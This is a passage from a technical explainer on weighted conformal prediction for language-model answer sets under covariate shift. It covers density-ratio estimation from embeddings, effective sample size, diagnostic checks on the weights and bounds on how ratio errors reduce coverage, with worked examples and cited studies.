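To see why, we can treat each prompt as a pair (z, s) of its embedding and the score of its correct answer. Under this condition, the density of a pair is P(z)k(s | z) in calibration and Q(z)k(s | z) in deployment, with the same k, so the ratio of the deployment density to the calibration density is Q(z)/P(z). This is ordinary covariate shift with the embedding in place of the prompt. The earlier proof therefore applies unchanged, and an exact embedding ratio restores the guarantee even if the embedding discards information that has no bearing on the score.

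Lin and colleagues prove a coverage bound that doesn't assume the weights are exact. The bound is the target coverage minus a penalty that depends on how much the score distribution at each calibration prompt's embedding differs from the one at the new prompt's embedding. The penalty is small if the score distribution changes little across the embeddings where the weight is concentrated. But the bound can be very pessimistic, because the penalty includes any difference between topics, even when the weights correct for it. In the two-topic example, the bound guarantees only about 42% coverage, although the weighted threshold achieves 90%.

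An embedding that captures topic but not difficulty violates the condition, as in the earlier shift from colds to drug interactions. Suppose half of the 200 medical calibration prompts are about colds, with scores spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6, and half are about drug interactions, with scores spread evenly from 0.6 to 1. The combined scores are then spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, as before. In deployment, medical prompts still make up 60% of traffic, but 80% of them are now about drug interactions.

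If the embedding shows only that a prompt is medical, the weights are still 0.5 and 3 and the threshold is still about 0.87. That threshold covers all general prompts and all questions about colds, but only two-thirds of the questions about drug interactions. Questions about drug interactions are now 48% of traffic, so coverage is 40% + 12% + 32% = 84%. The classifier's probabilities don't reveal the problem, because they are exactly right given the embedding. An embedding that separated the two kinds of medical question would give them weights of 1.2 and 4.8, which would raise the threshold to about 0.92 and coverage to 90%.

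A partial correction can be worse than none. Meghrazi and Li construct an example with four equally common kinds of input, which can be read as two topics with two kinds of prompt each. In the first topic, the answer sets miss the correct answer for 40% and 0% of prompts, and the true weights are 2 and 1. In the second, they miss it for 100% and 20%, and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The miss rate in deployment is 40%. The unweighted calibration data also give 40%, because two errors happen to cancel. Weighting by topic corrects only one of them and gives 30%.

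Adding detail to the embedding can also make the weights worse. If deployment prompts come through an app that adds a fixed greeting, a good encoder encodes the greeting, and the classifier separates deployment prompts from calibration prompts almost perfectly. The weights then become extreme even if the greeting has no effect on the scores. The ideal representation keeps only what affects the scores, but a general-purpose sentence encoder was trained to represent meaning, not how difficult a question is for a particular model.

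### Prompts, responses or answer scores

In the simplest setup, the classifier takes only the prompt as input. The team can then compute the weights without running the language model on the deployment prompts, and can reuse them for any scoring rule. But a question's wording may not show what makes it hard for the model.

The model's responses can reveal some of that difficulty, for example when repeated samples disagree. Using them requires no labels, but the team has to run the model on every unlabelled prompt. Noh and colleagues used this approach in their medical test.

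Including responses in the classifier's input helps only if the same model wrote the calibration and deployment responses, which was not the case in the test in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*. If different models wrote them, the classifier could separate the two sets by writing style alone. The weights would then be meaningless, though this failure would at least be visible in them. A classifier that used only the prompts would miss the change of model, and would find no shift if the prompts were alike.

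A third option is to use only the model's scores for the candidate answers, sorted from best to worst. For a four-option question, this reduces the input to four numbers that reflect the model's confidence but not the question's topic. Meghrazi and Li propose this option and compare it with embeddings.

Meghrazi and Li study backward conformal prediction, in which the user fixes the size of the answer set and the method estimates how often sets of that size miss the correct answer. Standard conformal prediction instead fixes the coverage and lets the size vary. The backward version suits a doctor who has time to consider only three diagnoses. They extend it to covariate shift and prove that its guarantees hold if the density ratio is known. In nearly all their runs, their main estimate is the weighted miss rate, which is the total weight of the calibration inputs whose sets missed the correct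 answer, divided by the total weight of all calibration inputs.

Errors in the weights therefore matter only if they change the share of weight on the misses. Similarly, they affect the weighted threshold only if they change the share of weight on scores above some cut-off, since the estimated coverage at each cut-off depends only on that share.

For large calibration samples, Meghrazi and Li split the error of the estimate into two parts. One is the error in estimating the ratio of the chosen representation, counted on the misses. The other is the *reliability shift*, which is how much more often the sets miss in deployment than in calibration on inputs that look the same in that representation. In the drug-interaction example, the topic weights are exact, so only the reliability shift remains. The sets miss on 17% of medical prompts in calibration and 27% in deployment. Medical prompts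 make up 60% of traffic, so this ten-point increase accounts for the six points of lost coverage.

Under covariate shift, weighting on the full input avoids reliability shift, but its density ratio is the hardest to estimate. The density ratio of the sorted scores is much easier to estimate, but weighting on them is enough only if a given pattern of confidence is as trustworthy in deployment as in calibration. This is a serious limitation for language models, which can be confidently wrong more often on unfamiliar subjects.

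### What the experiments found

Meghrazi and Li first used a dataset of dry beans, with 16 measurements per bean and seven varieties to predict. They knew the true weights because they set the shift themselves, making beans that were hard for the model to classify more common in the test data. They trained the domain classifier on 500 held-out calibration beans and 1,000 unlabelled test beans. The table gives the results for prediction sets of one label under the milder of two shifts. The true miss rate in this case was 27.4%.

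| How they obtained the weights | Mean squared error of the weights | Error in the estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| True ratio | 0 | −0.6 points |
| Boosted trees on the 16 measurements | 3.17 | −8.1 points |
| The same, with Platt scaling | 2.27 | −12.1 points |
| Logistic regression on the measurements | 2.82 | −16.5 points |
| Boosted trees on the sorted scores | 5.36 | +4.2 points |

The weights with the largest squared error gave the best estimate apart from the true ratio. Platt scaling made the weights more accurate on average but made the estimate worse. Squared error includes the weights of all the beans, many of which the model classifies correctly, while the miss rate depends only on the weight of the misses. Least-squares importance fitting has the same problem because it minimises this squared error. It is still sensible to require calibrated probabilities, but better calibration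 does not always bring coverage closer to the target.

This experiment favoured the sorted scores, because Meghrazi and Li defined hard beans by the model's uncertainty, which the sorted scores fully determine. When they instead shifted the data along one of the shape measurements, which the sorted scores do not determine, the score weights followed the true weights less closely than the measurement weights did. The score weights still gave a slightly better estimate. For the milder shift, their error was 0.1 points, compared with 1.1 for the measurement weights.

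The image experiments are a harder test. Calibration used clean photographs in ten classes, and deployment used versions with noise, blur, fog, low contrast or compression. The image models' embeddings had 320 and 128 numbers, while the score weights used only ten sorted scores. Score weights came closer than embedding weights to the true miss rate in 71 of 90 combinations of model, corruption and set size. Where clean and corrupted embeddings overlapped reasonably well, the average error was 2.9 points with score weights and 4.2 with embedding weights. Where a classifier could separate them almost perfectly, the average error was 17.8 points with score weights and 20.9 with embedding weights.

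Score weights still underestimated the miss rate in 62 of the 90 combinations. Their error had a correlation of about 0.94 with a rough measure of the reliability shift, so most of it seems to come from models that stayed confident on images they got wrong. Meghrazi and Li computed that measure from the test labels, which a deployed system doesn't have. They leave open whether a small labelled sample from deployment would be enough to correct the estimate.

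Ordinary weighted conformal prediction with the score weights, at an average set size of two, kept to its stated error rate in only 5 of the 21 combinations with reasonable overlap. A simpler estimator, which uses no density ratio and counts the share of test images below a confidence cut-off, was more accurate than score weights on the corrupted images. But it has no guarantee under covariate shift, and on the hard beans it overstated the miss rate by 21 points under the milder shift and 46 under the stronger one.

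None of these data are text. An image model computes its scores from its own embedding, so the embedding already contains everything in the sorted scores. A sentence encoder, however, is separate from the language model and doesn't use its confidence as an input, so the prompt embedding and the answer scores carry different information. A domain classifier could use both, which would probably help with hidden changes in difficulty but would add a few inputs. If the model's probabilities aren't available, the frequencies of different answers among repeated samples could replace them.

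### How many unlabelled prompts a team needs

Published work gives examples of unlabelled sample sizes but no general minimum. Lin and colleagues say that the method needs enough unlabelled prompts to estimate the shift reliably, but they give no number. Their deployment prompts were questions from 17 subjects, averaging about 590 per subject, with the answers hidden. Meghrazi and Li used 1,000 to 2,000 unlabelled inputs. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* found about 190 sufficient on its aircraft-wing data, where the ratio was easy to estimate.

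If a topic makes up 5% of deployment prompts, estimating its share from a sample of 200 gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, nearly a third of the share itself. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.7 points. Error in the topic's calibration share matters just as much. If only 20 of 1,000 calibration prompts are on the topic, that share is uncertain by about a fifth, however many deployment prompts the team collects. More unlabelled prompts from the calibration source would reduce this error.

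No such simple formula exists for a classifier with 384 inputs, because the answer depends on how complicated the true ratio is. A team can instead refit the classifier on random halves of its unlabelled prompts and compare the resulting thresholds. If the thresholds differ enough to change which answers the system keeps, the sample is too small or the representation too detailed. Stable thresholds do not prove that the weights are right, since a classifier that cannot detect difficulty will miss it in both halves.

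## How strong shift shrinks the effective sample size

Weighting makes the calibration sample more like the deployment mix, but the threshold then depends mainly on fewer prompts. If ten prompts carry most of the weight, the threshold is about as reliable as one set from ten prompts, however many the team labelled. The effective sample size, n_eff, measures this loss. It depends only on the weights, so a team can compute it before paying for any labels.

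### What a weighted sample is worth

For weights w₁ to wₙ, the effective sample size is

n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

The formula for effective sample size comes from the variance of a weighted average. The plain average of n independent measurements with the same variance σ² has variance σ²/n. With fixed weights, their weighted average has variance σ²(w₁² + … + wₙ²)/(w₁ + … + wₙ)², which equals σ²/n_eff. The weighted average is therefore as precise as a plain average of n_eff measurements. The value of n_eff is n when the weights are equal and 1 when one measurement has all the weight.

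In large samples, n_eff depends only on n and on how far apart the two mixes are. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n² gives n times the squared average weight, divided by the average squared weight. If the weights are the true density ratios r, their average approaches 1 and the average of their squares approaches E_P[r²], where P is the calibration distribution. The chi-square divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is χ² = E_P[(r − 1)²] = E_P[r²] − 1. So

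n_eff ≈ n / (1 + χ²).

When the ratio depends only on the topic, 1 + χ² is the sum of qₖ²/pₖ over the topics, where qₖ is the deployment share and pₖ the calibration share. In the two-topic example, with 800 general and 200 medical calibration prompts and a 40/60 deployment mix, the sum is 0.16/0.8 + 0.36/0.2 = 2, so the effective sample size is 1,000/2 = 500.

If the calibration sample had 990 general and 10 medical prompts, the sum would be 0.16/0.99 + 0.36/0.01 = 36.2, and the effective sample size of the 1,000 prompts would be about 28. Each medical prompt would have a weight of 60, and the ten together would have 60% of the total weight. A new medical prompt would also have a weight of 60, so the test-point mass would rise from 0.3% to 5.7%. At a 90% target, the threshold for that prompt would be the largest of the ten medical scores. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*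 (2026), which applies weighted conformal prediction to anomaly detection, also describes how a few calibration points carry most of the mass and the test point's share tends to grow when n_eff is small.

### Many small differences add up

Embeddings can lose most of a sample even when no single feature has changed much. Suppose the calibration embeddings follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the deployment embeddings follow the same distribution with its mean moved by a vector δ. The density ratio is then

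r(x) = exp(δ·x − ‖δ‖²/2),

where ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all dimensions. Averaging r² over the calibration distribution gives exp(‖δ‖²), so

n_eff ≈ n · exp(−‖δ‖²).

The sentence encoder that Lin and colleagues used has 384 dimensions. If the mean shifts by 0.1 standard deviations in each dimension, ‖δ‖² is 3.84, and 2,000 calibration prompts have an effective sample size of about 43. If it shifts by 0.15, ‖δ‖² is 8.64, and the effective sample size falls to 0.35.

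With a shift of 0.1 in one dimension, a classifier using only that dimension would rank a random deployment prompt above a random calibration prompt 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The best classifier using all 384 dimensions would do so 92% of the time. When a domain classifier separates the two sets this well, it suggests that n_eff is small and is not evidence that the weights will be good.

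Real embeddings are not Gaussian, and their dimensions are correlated, so these figures show how fast the loss can grow but do not predict it for a given encoder. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) proves more generally that adding features can never raise the large-sample value of n_eff, and recommends reducing the number of dimensions before weighting. In the Gaussian example, using 20 dimensions instead of 384, with the same shift of 0.1 in each, would give the 2,000 prompts an effective sample size of about 1,640.

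### From n_eff to the spread of coverage

With a smaller effective sample, coverage varies more from one calibration sample to the next. The usual rule of thumb replaces n with n_eff in the unweighted formula:

standard deviation of coverage ≈ √(α(1 − α)/n_eff).

At a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about 1.3 percentage points for an n_eff of 500, 4.6 for 43 and 5.7 for 28. With an n_eff of 28, a threshold that covers only 80% of deployment prompts would not be very surprising.

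*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* tested this idea on the aircraft-wing data. In each trial, Tibshirani and colleagues also ran the unweighted method on unshifted data, using only n_eff randomly chosen calibration points. The spread of coverage closely matched that of the weighted method on shifted data, so the smaller effective sample explained the extra variation.

The rule assumes that the prediction sets miss the correct answer equally often for prompts with large and small weights. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, derives the large-sample variance without this assumption. Provided that χ² is finite and the scores have a continuous distribution, it is

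[α²(1 + χ²) + α(1 − 2α) · r_miss] / n,

where r_miss is the average density ratio of the deployment prompts whose correct answer the set misses. Over all deployment prompts, the average ratio is 1 + χ². If r_miss has that value too, the formula reduces to α(1 − α)/n_eff.

In the two-topic example, the average ratio in deployment is 2, but all the misses are medical and have a ratio of 3. The standard deviation is therefore 1.6 points, not the 1.3 that the rule gives. The rule underestimates it because deployment has shifted towards harder prompts, and this kind of shift also makes weighting necessary.

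In Pournaderi's simulations, three shifts had the same χ², so 2,000 calibration points had an effective sample size of 875 in each case. At a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage still differed between the shifts. It was 1.1 percentage points when the shift favoured points with large scores, 1.0 when the weights were unrelated to the scores and 0.75 when the shift favoured points with small scores. The variances over 20,000 simulated calibration samples closely matched the formula.

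The gap between the actual variance of coverage and what n_eff suggests can be wider for a rare group. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration distribution and 1% of deployment. Its members have a ratio of about 21, but χ² is only 0.2, so n_eff is 83% of n. At a 95% target, however, if the misses fall on the prompts with the largest ratios, the variance is about four times what n_eff suggests. This worst case can be computed without labels, because r_miss is then the average ratio among the α share of deployment prompts with the largest ratios. The same paper proves that for every threshold rule there is some score distribution under which coverage varies by at least the order of √((1 + χ²)α(1 − α)/n). Much of the extra variation therefore comes from the shift itself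 rather than from the choice of weighted quantiles.

Once the calibration prompts have labels, a team can estimate the variance directly as

Σ wᵢ²(Mᵢ − α)² / (Σ wᵢ)²,

where Mᵢ is 1 if score i is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. This takes account of which prompts have the large weights. It is less dependable when a few weights dominate. In simulations with heavy-tailed weights, Pournaderi found that samples whose largest weights fell below the threshold tended to have both a large coverage error and a small estimated variance.

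These formulas all assume large samples, and the sample with ten medical prompts is too small for them. The rule of thumb gives a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and Pournaderi's formula gives 7.2. The threshold for medical prompts is the largest of ten scores, so we can calculate coverage directly. It averages about 94.5%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The large test-point mass pushes the average above the target, but in one in twenty calibration samples, the threshold covers less than 74% of medical prompts.

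### How many prompts importance sampling needs

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from weighted samples of another. The weighted share of calibration scores above a threshold is one such estimate. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) reviews bounds showing that importance sampling is accurate for every bounded quantity, including a miss rate, when n is much larger than 1 + χ².

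A smaller sample may be enough. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the required size is roughly exp(L), where L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log r over deployment prompts. This size is never larger than 1 + χ². If log r typically varies by s around L, a sample somewhat larger than exp(L + s) is enough for good accuracy, but with a sample well below exp(L − s), some averages will probably be wrong.

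The Kullback–Leibler sample size can be much smaller than the one based on variance. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples uses samples of 100 fair coin flips to learn about 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The Kullback–Leibler size is about 3,700 samples, whereas the variance calculation gives about 2.8 million. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the average error can be moderate above the Kullback–Leibler size even when χ² is infinite.

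For the Gaussian embeddings, L is ‖δ‖²/2, so the larger shift needs roughly exp(4.32), or 75 prompts, whereas 1 + χ² is about 5,650. Even so, 2,000 prompts may be too few. Log r has a standard deviation of 2.9 in deployment, and one standard deviation either side of L gives a range of 4 to 1,400 prompts. At 2,000 prompts, Chatterjee and Diaconis's upper bound on the average error is greater than 1, which is uninformative because the error in a proportion cannot exceed 1. They warn that their bounds may not be tight.

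Their separate result for rare events is more useful for setting a threshold because it concerns only the misses. Without a shift, the required sample size is 1/α, or ten prompts at a 90% target. If all the misses have the same ratio r, the required size is r/α, which is 30 prompts for the original two-topic sample and 600 for the one with ten medical prompts. A sample of the required size contains, on average, one score above the correct threshold, so a team needs several times as many prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the second sample would contain fewer than two such scores on average.

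### Healthy values from bad weights

n_eff depends on estimated weights, so errors in the weights change it. A classifier that understates the difference between calibration and deployment prompts gives weights that are too equal, which makes n_eff too high. The table shows how n_eff changes for the 800/200 sample with the over- and under-confident classifiers from the previous section.

| Weights (general, medical) | n_eff | Weighted medical share | Coverage in deployment |
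|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting (1, 1) | 1,000 | 20% | 70% |
| Too smooth (0.5, 1.5) | 754 | 43% | 86% |
| Correct (0.5, 3) | 500 | 60% | 90% |
| Too extreme (0.5, 9.5) | 290 | 83% | 93% |

The higher the n_eff here, the lower the coverage. A team that chose its classifier by n_eff would choose not to weight at all.

The same problem arises when choosing an embedding. In the drug-interaction example, the embedding that captured only the topic has an n_eff of 500, while the one that restored 90% coverage has an n_eff of 378. Maia Polo and Vicente proved that discarding information never lowers the large-sample n_eff, so a high value does not establish that an embedding has kept the relevant information.

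Clipping the weights or resampling the calibration set can also hide a shift. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate ratios from distances between embedded trajectories, clip them to a fixed range and use n_eff to judge whether further adaptation is worthwhile. If every weight lies between 0.1 and 10, n_eff cannot fall below 3.9% of n, however large the shift. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that all weights are equal after resampling, so n_eff equals n even if the new sample consists of copies of one point. A team that resamples its calibration set, as Noh and colleagues did, should compute n_eff before resampling.

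The computed n_eff can be misleading even when the weights are exact. Elvira and colleagues note that it always lies between 1 and n, even when the true variance is infinite. A finite sample also tends to miss the rare prompts with the largest ratios. In the Gaussian example with a shift of 0.15 per dimension, a typical sample of 2,000 prompts gives an n_eff of around 20, while the large-sample value is 0.35. With a shift of 0.1, the sample typically gives around 100 instead of 43.

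The most serious gap in n_eff is that it doesn't account for deployment prompts that have no counterpart in calibration. In the earlier case, law questions make up 5% of deployment prompts and none of the calibration prompts. If the rest of the traffic is still 40% general and 60% medical, the weights of the calibration prompts all shrink by the same factor, which cancels in the formula, so n_eff stays at 500. It would still be 500 if law questions made up 15% of traffic, which is too much for any finite threshold to guarantee the target coverage.

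n_eff describes random variation and says nothing about bias, and a small labelled sample from deployment can help to separate the two. Malz, Ashton and Colombo (2026), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction*, used n_eff to draw 99% bands around the target coverage. When they created the covariate shift themselves, the weighted method stayed within the bands. When they calibrated on one simulated dataset and tested on another from a later observing run, weighting improved coverage but left it below the band. They concluded that the difference between the datasets was probably not a pure covariate shift.

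### Checks to run alongside n_eff

The simplest companion check is the largest weight as a share of the total. At a 90% target, only 10% of the weight lies above the threshold, so a single prompt with 6% of the weight, as in the sample with ten medical prompts, can move the threshold substantially. In the original sample, the largest share is 0.3%. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest accepting a sample size when the largest share, averaged over many simulated samples, is below a limit such as 1%. A team can estimate this average using unlabelled prompts from the calibration source.

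They prefer this check to a variance estimate. In the coin example, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small for samples of up to a million even though the actual error was large, but the largest share revealed the problem. They prove that the plain variance estimate is flawed as a test of convergence, and suspect but do not prove the same of self-normalised versions, which include n_eff.

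The largest share can also be misleadingly small when the calibration sample lacks a kind of prompt that is common in deployment, as an example adapted from Chatterjee and Diaconis shows. Suppose calibration prompts come from 10,000 equally common kinds, and one of these makes up half of deployment. A sample of 1,000 calibration prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of that kind. All the sampled prompts then have the same weight, so n_eff is 1,000 and the largest share is 0.1%. The earlier check on the average weight detects the problem, because the average is 0.5 instead of about 1. However, that check detects only large gaps. If the missing prompts are the 5% about law, the average is 0.95, which is within ordinary sampling error for 1,000 prompts.

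The tail of the classifier weights also needs checking, because the odds p/(1 − p) have no upper limit. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights and estimates its shape, k̂, which is larger for heavier tails. When k̂ is above 1/2, the fitted distribution has infinite variance, and n_eff is unreliable because it is based on the variance of the weights. More labels also help less. In a simulation by Pournaderi with a true shape of 2/3, the spread of coverage shrank roughly as n^(−0.36) between 250 and 16,000 calibration points, rather than as n^(−0.5). At that rate, four times as many labels would reduce the spread by about 40% instead of 50%.

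Neither of these checks can detect over-smoothed weights, but a team can find them by applying the balance check from the previous section to topic shares. In the table, the over-smoothed weights give medical prompts 43% of the total weight, although these prompts make up 60% of deployment traffic. With correct weights and an n_eff of 500, sampling error in the weighted share is about 2 points, so a 17-point gap clearly indicates a problem with the classifier. The comparison also reveals the missing law questions, which make up 5% of deployment traffic but receive no weight.

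The topics have to be fine enough to show shifts within a subject. With topic-only weights, the medical share stays at exactly 60% when questions shift from colds to drug interactions, so the weights pass the check. If the team counts the two kinds of question separately, it can see that drug interactions have 30% of the calibration weight but make up 48% of deployment prompts.

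## What errors in the estimated ratio do to coverage

The weighted guarantee holds for the true density ratio r, but a team has only an estimate ŵ. In the two-topic example, a classifier that gave medical prompts 43% of the weight instead of 60% reduced coverage by four percentage points. A general bound on such losses holds without assumptions about the language model or the scores.

### How much coverage an error can cost

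Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, proved this limit while building prediction intervals for how an individual would respond to a treatment. They first rescale the estimated weights to average 1 over the calibration distribution P, which leaves the threshold unchanged. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ E_P|ŵ(X) − r(X)|.

Coverage therefore falls below the target by at most half the mean absolute error of the weights.

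Weights that average 1 are the exact density ratio for some mix of prompts, though perhaps not the deployment mix. If prompts came from that mix, the weighted method would reach its target coverage. The total variation distance between that mix and the deployment mix is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two, and here it equals half the mean absolute error. One such event is that the set contains the correct answer, so coverage under the two mixes differs by at most this distance. This proof assumes that the team fitted the weight function on data other than the calibration prompts.

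Suppose the team thinks that medical prompts make up 50% of deployment, when they make up 60%. Its weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for general prompts and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for medical ones, instead of 0.5 and 3. The mean absolute error is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the bound guarantees only 80% coverage. The threshold drops only from 0.87 to 0.84, which still covers every general prompt and 80% of medical ones, so actual coverage is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 80% = 88%.

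The table gives the same comparison for the other weights used so far. When the weights depend only on these two topics, the bound on the coverage loss equals the error in the medical share.

| Weights | Weighted medical share (true share 60%) | Lowest coverage the bound allows | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Too smooth | 43% | 73% | 86% |
| Share misjudged as 50% | 50% | 80% | 88% |
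| Too extreme | 83% | 67% | 93% |

The bound is loose because it has to hold for any scores. Misjudging the share means treating 10% of deployment prompts as general when they are medical. At the threshold of 0.84, the sets miss 20% of medical prompts and no general ones, so the mistake lowers coverage by 20% of 10%, or two points. The bound also has to cover the case where the sets miss all of the misjudged prompts. It does not depend on the direction of the error, so it allows coverage as low as 67% in the last row, where actual coverage is above the target.

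The threshold leaves 10% of the *estimated* weight on the misses. If those weights are too low by a factor of 1.2, as they are here (2.5 instead of 3), the true miss rate is 12%. If they are too low by a factor of two, it is 20%.

*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* proves a tighter limit that takes the scores into account. It multiplies half the mean absolute error by the largest difference in miss rate between any two kinds of prompt, at any threshold. In the example, that difference is largest at a threshold of 0.6, where it reaches 50 points, so the limit on the loss is 10% × 50%, or five points instead of ten. The limit also includes an allowance for sampling error, because it holds with high probability for the one calibration sample the team has. The paper constructs a case where the loss equals this product exactly, so no general bound of this form can be smaller. A team can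 probe the difference in miss rates on its calibration prompts, but it can't measure the mean absolute error without knowing r.

The product also shows that errors in the weights do no harm if every kind of prompt has the same miss rate at every threshold. A team can get closer to this by predicting the 90% quantile of the scores for each kind of prompt and subtracting it from the scores of that kind. In the two-topic example, those quantiles are 0.54 and 0.92. Subtracting them makes the 90% quantile zero for both topics, so the threshold is zero and coverage is 90% whatever the weights. For intervals based on predicted quantiles, Lei and Candès prove that coverage is approximately right in large samples if either the weights or the quantiles are accurate. The quantiles are difficult to predict for language-model prompts, since this amounts to predicting which questions the model will get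 wrong.

### Why ratios go wrong on embeddings

A domain classifier that separates the two sets of prompts almost perfectly returns probabilities close to 0 or 1, and near 1, small errors in the probability cause large errors in the odds. If the correct probability is 0.995 and the classifier returns 0.99, the odds are 99 instead of 199, and the prompt gets about half the weight it should. An error of 0.001 changes the odds by about 40 near 0.995, but by only 0.004 near 0.5.

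Training does little to prevent this because classifiers usually minimise the log loss, which for such prompts rises by only about 0.0015 on average when the prediction is 0.99 instead of 0.995. Calibration prompts are also scarce where the weights are large. Among 1,000 pooled prompts with a correct probability of 0.995, only about five come from calibration. There could easily be three or seven by chance, which would make the odds about 330 or 140.

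Small errors in the estimated ratio add up in high dimensions. Suppose the Gaussian embeddings have 384 dimensions and there is no shift. The team knows the formula for the ratio and estimates the mean shift δ as the difference between the sample means of 2,000 unlabelled prompts from each source. Each coordinate of the estimate is off by only about 0.03 standard deviations, but over 384 coordinates these errors give the log of the weights a standard deviation of 0.62, so many weights are wrong by a factor of nearly two. Weighting is unnecessary here, and it cuts the effective sample size by about a third.

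In this example, the bound of Lei and Candès allows coverage to fall by up to 24 percentage points, but the actual loss is likely to be far smaller. If the score depends on a single direction in the embedding space, the estimated mix shifts by about 0.03 standard deviations along that direction, and coverage changes by around half a point. The risk is greater when the errors correlate with difficulty, for example when a classifier consistently underweights hard questions.

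When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate at telling them apart and still give a poor estimate of their density ratio. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this extreme case the *density chasm*. In the paper's experiments, it occurred once the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeded about 20 nats (the unit of divergence for natural logarithms). For the Gaussian embeddings, 20 nats corresponds to a mean shift of about a third of a standard deviation in each dimension.

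A large difference between two distributions can make the estimated ratio inaccurate even when the classifier has the correct form and is fitted well. In a one-dimensional example, one Gaussian was a million times narrower than the other. The classifier had the correct form and a single unknown parameter, fitted by grid search, which ruled out a wrong model or poor optimisation as the cause of error. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far from the correct value, and the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

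Their remedy is to build a chain of intermediate datasets, for instance by blending a vector from each source in gradually changing proportions. A classifier estimates the ratio between each pair of neighbouring datasets, which are hard to tell apart, and multiplying these ratios gives the full ratio. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) uses multinomial logistic regression, a classifier with more than two classes, for the same problem. It also points out that an invertible transformation of the features leaves the ratio unchanged. Re-encoding the prompts therefore can't bring the two sets closer together unless the new encoding discards information.

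Even an exact ratio would not give a useful conformal threshold at such distances, because by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule a divergence of 20 nats requires roughly e²⁰, or 485 million, calibration prompts. Telescoping could still help with moderate shifts, where the effective sample size is large enough but a single classifier estimates the ratio badly. None of the experiments with telescoping concern conformal coverage.

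Most older theory of ratio estimation assumed that the ratio was bounded. Many simple shifts violate this assumption, including any change in the mean of a Gaussian. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, prove that neural networks trained with a least-squares or logistic loss can still attain the standard optimal error rates, up to logarithmic factors. How quickly the tail of the ratio decays matters most. If very large ratios are exponentially rare among calibration inputs, inputs whose ratio exceeds a multiple of log n add almost nothing to the error.

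An optimal rate can still be very slow. For a function with two bounded derivatives in d dimensions, the standard rate for the squared error is n^(−4/(4 + d)). Halving the squared error therefore takes about 11 times as many prompts with ten inputs, like the sorted answer scores in the image experiments, and 2⁹⁷ times as many with 384 inputs. These figures describe the worst case over all smooth ratios. A real shift may have a much simpler structure, but the data don't guarantee that it does.

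In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) estimate a bounded relative ratio instead of the unbounded density ratio r. The relative ratio compares the deployment distribution with a mixture of the deployment and calibration distributions, so its maximum is known. They truncate the estimate and then convert it back to r. With an equal mixture, the relative ratio is 2r/(1 + r), which is twice the deployment probability that a domain classifier estimates from two sets of equal size. Converting back means taking the odds of this probability, which amplifies errors when the probability is near one, so the truncation has to limit them. Their convergence guarantees require r to have a finite moment of order greater than two.

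Both papers apply their results to fitting a regression, not to calibrating a threshold. Xu and colleagues find that a regression fitted without weights can beat a weighted one when the ratio's tail is light enough. This finding does not carry over to calibration, because covariate shift leaves the best prediction for each input unchanged but can change the correct threshold, which depends on how common each kind of input is.

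### When estimated weights beat the true ones

Errors in the weights do not always make coverage less reliable. In the paper on weighted conformal prediction that gave the variance formula for coverage, Pournaderi also studies weights estimated from the calibration prompts. If the ratio belongs to a correctly specified parametric model, such as a logistic domain classifier with a fixed set of bounded features, coverage can vary less with the estimated ratio than with the true one.

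Suppose the team in the two-topic example knows the deployment shares exactly. If its 1,000 calibration prompts happen to include 210 medical ones instead of 200, the true weights of 0.5 and 3 give medical prompts 61.5% of the total weight. The group-weighted method estimates the weights from the shares in the sample, so it gives medical prompts exactly 60%. This cancels the sampling error in the topic shares, and the standard deviation of coverage is 1.58 points, compared with 1.61 for the true weights. If the team estimates the calibration shares from 1,000 separate prompts, it adds a second sampling error without cancelling the first, and the standard deviation rises to 1.64.

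The differences are tiny here, and the deployment distribution usually has to be estimated too. Pournaderi works this out for a one-dimensional Gaussian whose mean shifts. When the calibration prompts are also used to estimate the ratio, the variance is the same as with the true weights if there are as many unlabelled deployment prompts as calibration prompts, and smaller if there are more deployment prompts. Estimating the ratio with a separate sample from the calibration source always adds variance.

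This seems to conflict with the earlier advice to weight prompts with a classifier trained on other data, but the two apply to classifiers of different flexibility. Pournaderi's results hold in the limit of large samples, for models of restricted complexity that can't memorise individual prompts. The theorems for parametric ratios do not cover boosted trees on 384-dimensional embeddings, which can memorise prompts.

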